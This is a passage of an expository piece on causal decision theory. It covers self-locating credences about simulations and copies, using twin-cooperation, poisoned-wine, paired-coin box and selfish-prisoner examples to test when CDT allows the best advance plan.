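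A second version of the twins' story illustrates this. Dorothea takes medicine that makes her choose at random 20% of the time, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates on each waking with probability √(0.8p + 0.1), and therefore cooperates on both with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Her probability on each waking is not a polynomial in p, so no fixed number of simulations will reproduce it. In advance, Dorothea's payoff is 2 + (0.8p + 0.1), so always cooperating is best. With N simulations on each waking, the causal gain from cooperating is close to 0.8/(2N + 1). This gain shrinks as N grows but stays positive, so when N is large enough, CDT allows no policy except always cooperating.

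The third method needs no simulations. Cooper and colleagues call it Generalised Generalised Thirding. It gives each dependant a weight ρ and a set of responses τ(a), one for each act a, such that for a small step ε from the plan π towards a:

F(π + ε(a − π)) = F(π) + ερ(τ(a) − F(π)) + o(ε)

When the plan shifts slightly towards a, the dependant's behaviour shifts ρ times as far towards τ(a). The agent's credence that it is at a dependant's position is proportional to ρ multiplied by the expected number of times the dependant is there. CDT then allows exactly the plans that meet Oesterheld and Conitzer's condition, including the best one.

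In the medicine example, suitable weights are 0.8 for Dorothea and 2 for each of Theodora's wakings, which makes Dorothea's credence in being herself 0.8/4.8, or 1/6. If she is herself, cooperating costs 2. If she is at one of Theodora's wakings, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. The expected gain from cooperating is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2, or 1/6.

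The problem does not fix these credences, so they are hard to accept as beliefs about who one is. If the agent plans to cooperate, other permissible weights make Dorothea's credence in being herself 1/3 and give the same advice. In the first version of the story, Theodora could run a fourth simulation on each waking and ignore it. Dorothea's credence in being herself would then fall from 1/7 to 1/9, but CDT would allow the same plans as before. If the simulations are real, there is a fact about how many Theodora runs, but if they are only a way of representing F, any number that produces the right behaviour will do.

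The paper also drops the usual requirement that a person give credence only to positions that look like her own. Under that requirement, if the twins wore shoes of different colours, Dorothea could see that she was not Theodora, and causal reasoning would lead her to defect. The paper therefore lets her credences cover anything whose behaviour depends on her plan. This is easier to defend if Theodora simulates Dorothea, since a good simulation would include the shoes.

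### Poisoned wine and paired coins

Cooper and colleagues proved that if F can jump, no reasonable credences will always make the best advance plan consistent with CDT. In their counterexample, a predictor leaves a person a bottle of wine, which it poisons if it predicts that she will drink with any positive probability. She would like to drink good wine but would much rather go without than drink poison, so the best plan is never to drink.

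Suppose she is certain that she will follow this plan. The wine is then good, so if she is the real person, she would do better to drink it. If she is somehow in the predictor's position, choosing to drink might cause the predictor to add poison, but nobody would be harmed, because the real person is going to leave the bottle alone. So as long as she gives some credence to being the real person, she has a reason to drink. The theorem requires only that she give some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, and none to positions that her plan makes impossible.

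The example needs a predictor who can tell a probability of zero from a probability of one in a billion. A predictor who ran a fixed number of simulations could not, because an agent who hardly ever drank would usually pass. The chance of poison would then rise smoothly from zero with her probability of drinking, and the best plan would include an occasional drink. The jump is more plausible if the predictor can read the agent's source code and calculate her probabilities directly.

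The other counterexample concerns copies whose random choices are not independent. A player may pay $1 for one of two boxes or decline both. Before she chooses, the predictor simulates her and puts $3 in the box that the simulation did not take. If the simulation declines both, the predictor puts the $3 in a random box.

If the player and the simulation toss separate coins, the best plan is to take each box half the time. With this plan, the player finds the $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. It is also the only plan a causal thirder can keep to.

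If the simulation's coin always matches the real player's, the real player will always take the same box as the simulation, find it empty and lose $1, so the best plan is to decline. But a causal theorist who holds the simulation's choice fixed always expects to profit from buying. At least one of the boxes has no more than an even chance of being the simulation's choice, so buying that box for $1 seems to bring an expected profit of at least 50 cents. This is true even if she is certain that the simulation declines. If she is the simulation and expects the real player to decline, her choice makes no difference, so any credence in being the real player gives her a reason to buy a box.

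Matching coins matter for exact copies because two runs of a deterministic program on the same input will always make the same "random" choices unless something outside the program supplies different numbers. Cooper and colleagues cite Oesterheld and Conitzer's finding that when agents cannot randomize, CDT may allow no plan, or only plans that are certain to lose money. The theorems therefore suit copies with separate sources of chance better than they suit the perfect duplicates of many thought experiments. CDT still favours taking one box in Neal's game with a single perfect simulation, because the gain does not depend on what the other player does.

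### One payoff for every copy

All these theorems use a single function, u, for the value of each final result, so the driver at the second exit wants what the driver at the first exit wanted. When Dorothea imagines being a simulation in Theodora's head, she still wants to shorten Dorothea's sentence, although the real Theodora cares only about her own sentence.

The theorem fails without this assumption. In Carlsmith's case of two identical, selfish prisoners, each would choose in advance for both to decline the $1,000, but neither has a causal reason to decline, however they divide their credence between the two cells.

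The method of Cooper and colleagues makes CDT favour declining in this game by changing what the other prisoner wants. The player supposes that the other prisoner may be a simulation of him that wants the original to get the money. If he thinks he is equally likely to be the original or the simulation, he expects to gain as much by declining as by taking one box in Neal's game with one simulation. A prisoner who knows that the man in the other cell wants the money for himself has no reason to suppose this about him.

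The same assumption prevents the theorems from settling the "sim" button puzzle, in which self-interested players could create copies of themselves. The theorems allow a choice to affect the number of copies, as the driver's choice at the first exit does by determining whether he will face a second one. But the woman at the buttons and her copies each care about a different payoff. The best advance plan would be "sim" if they all valued the original's payoff or the total for everyone, and "not sim" if they all valued the average. A causal thirder could keep to the best plan in each case, but the theorems do not determine which of these values a self-interested person should adopt before she knows who she will be.
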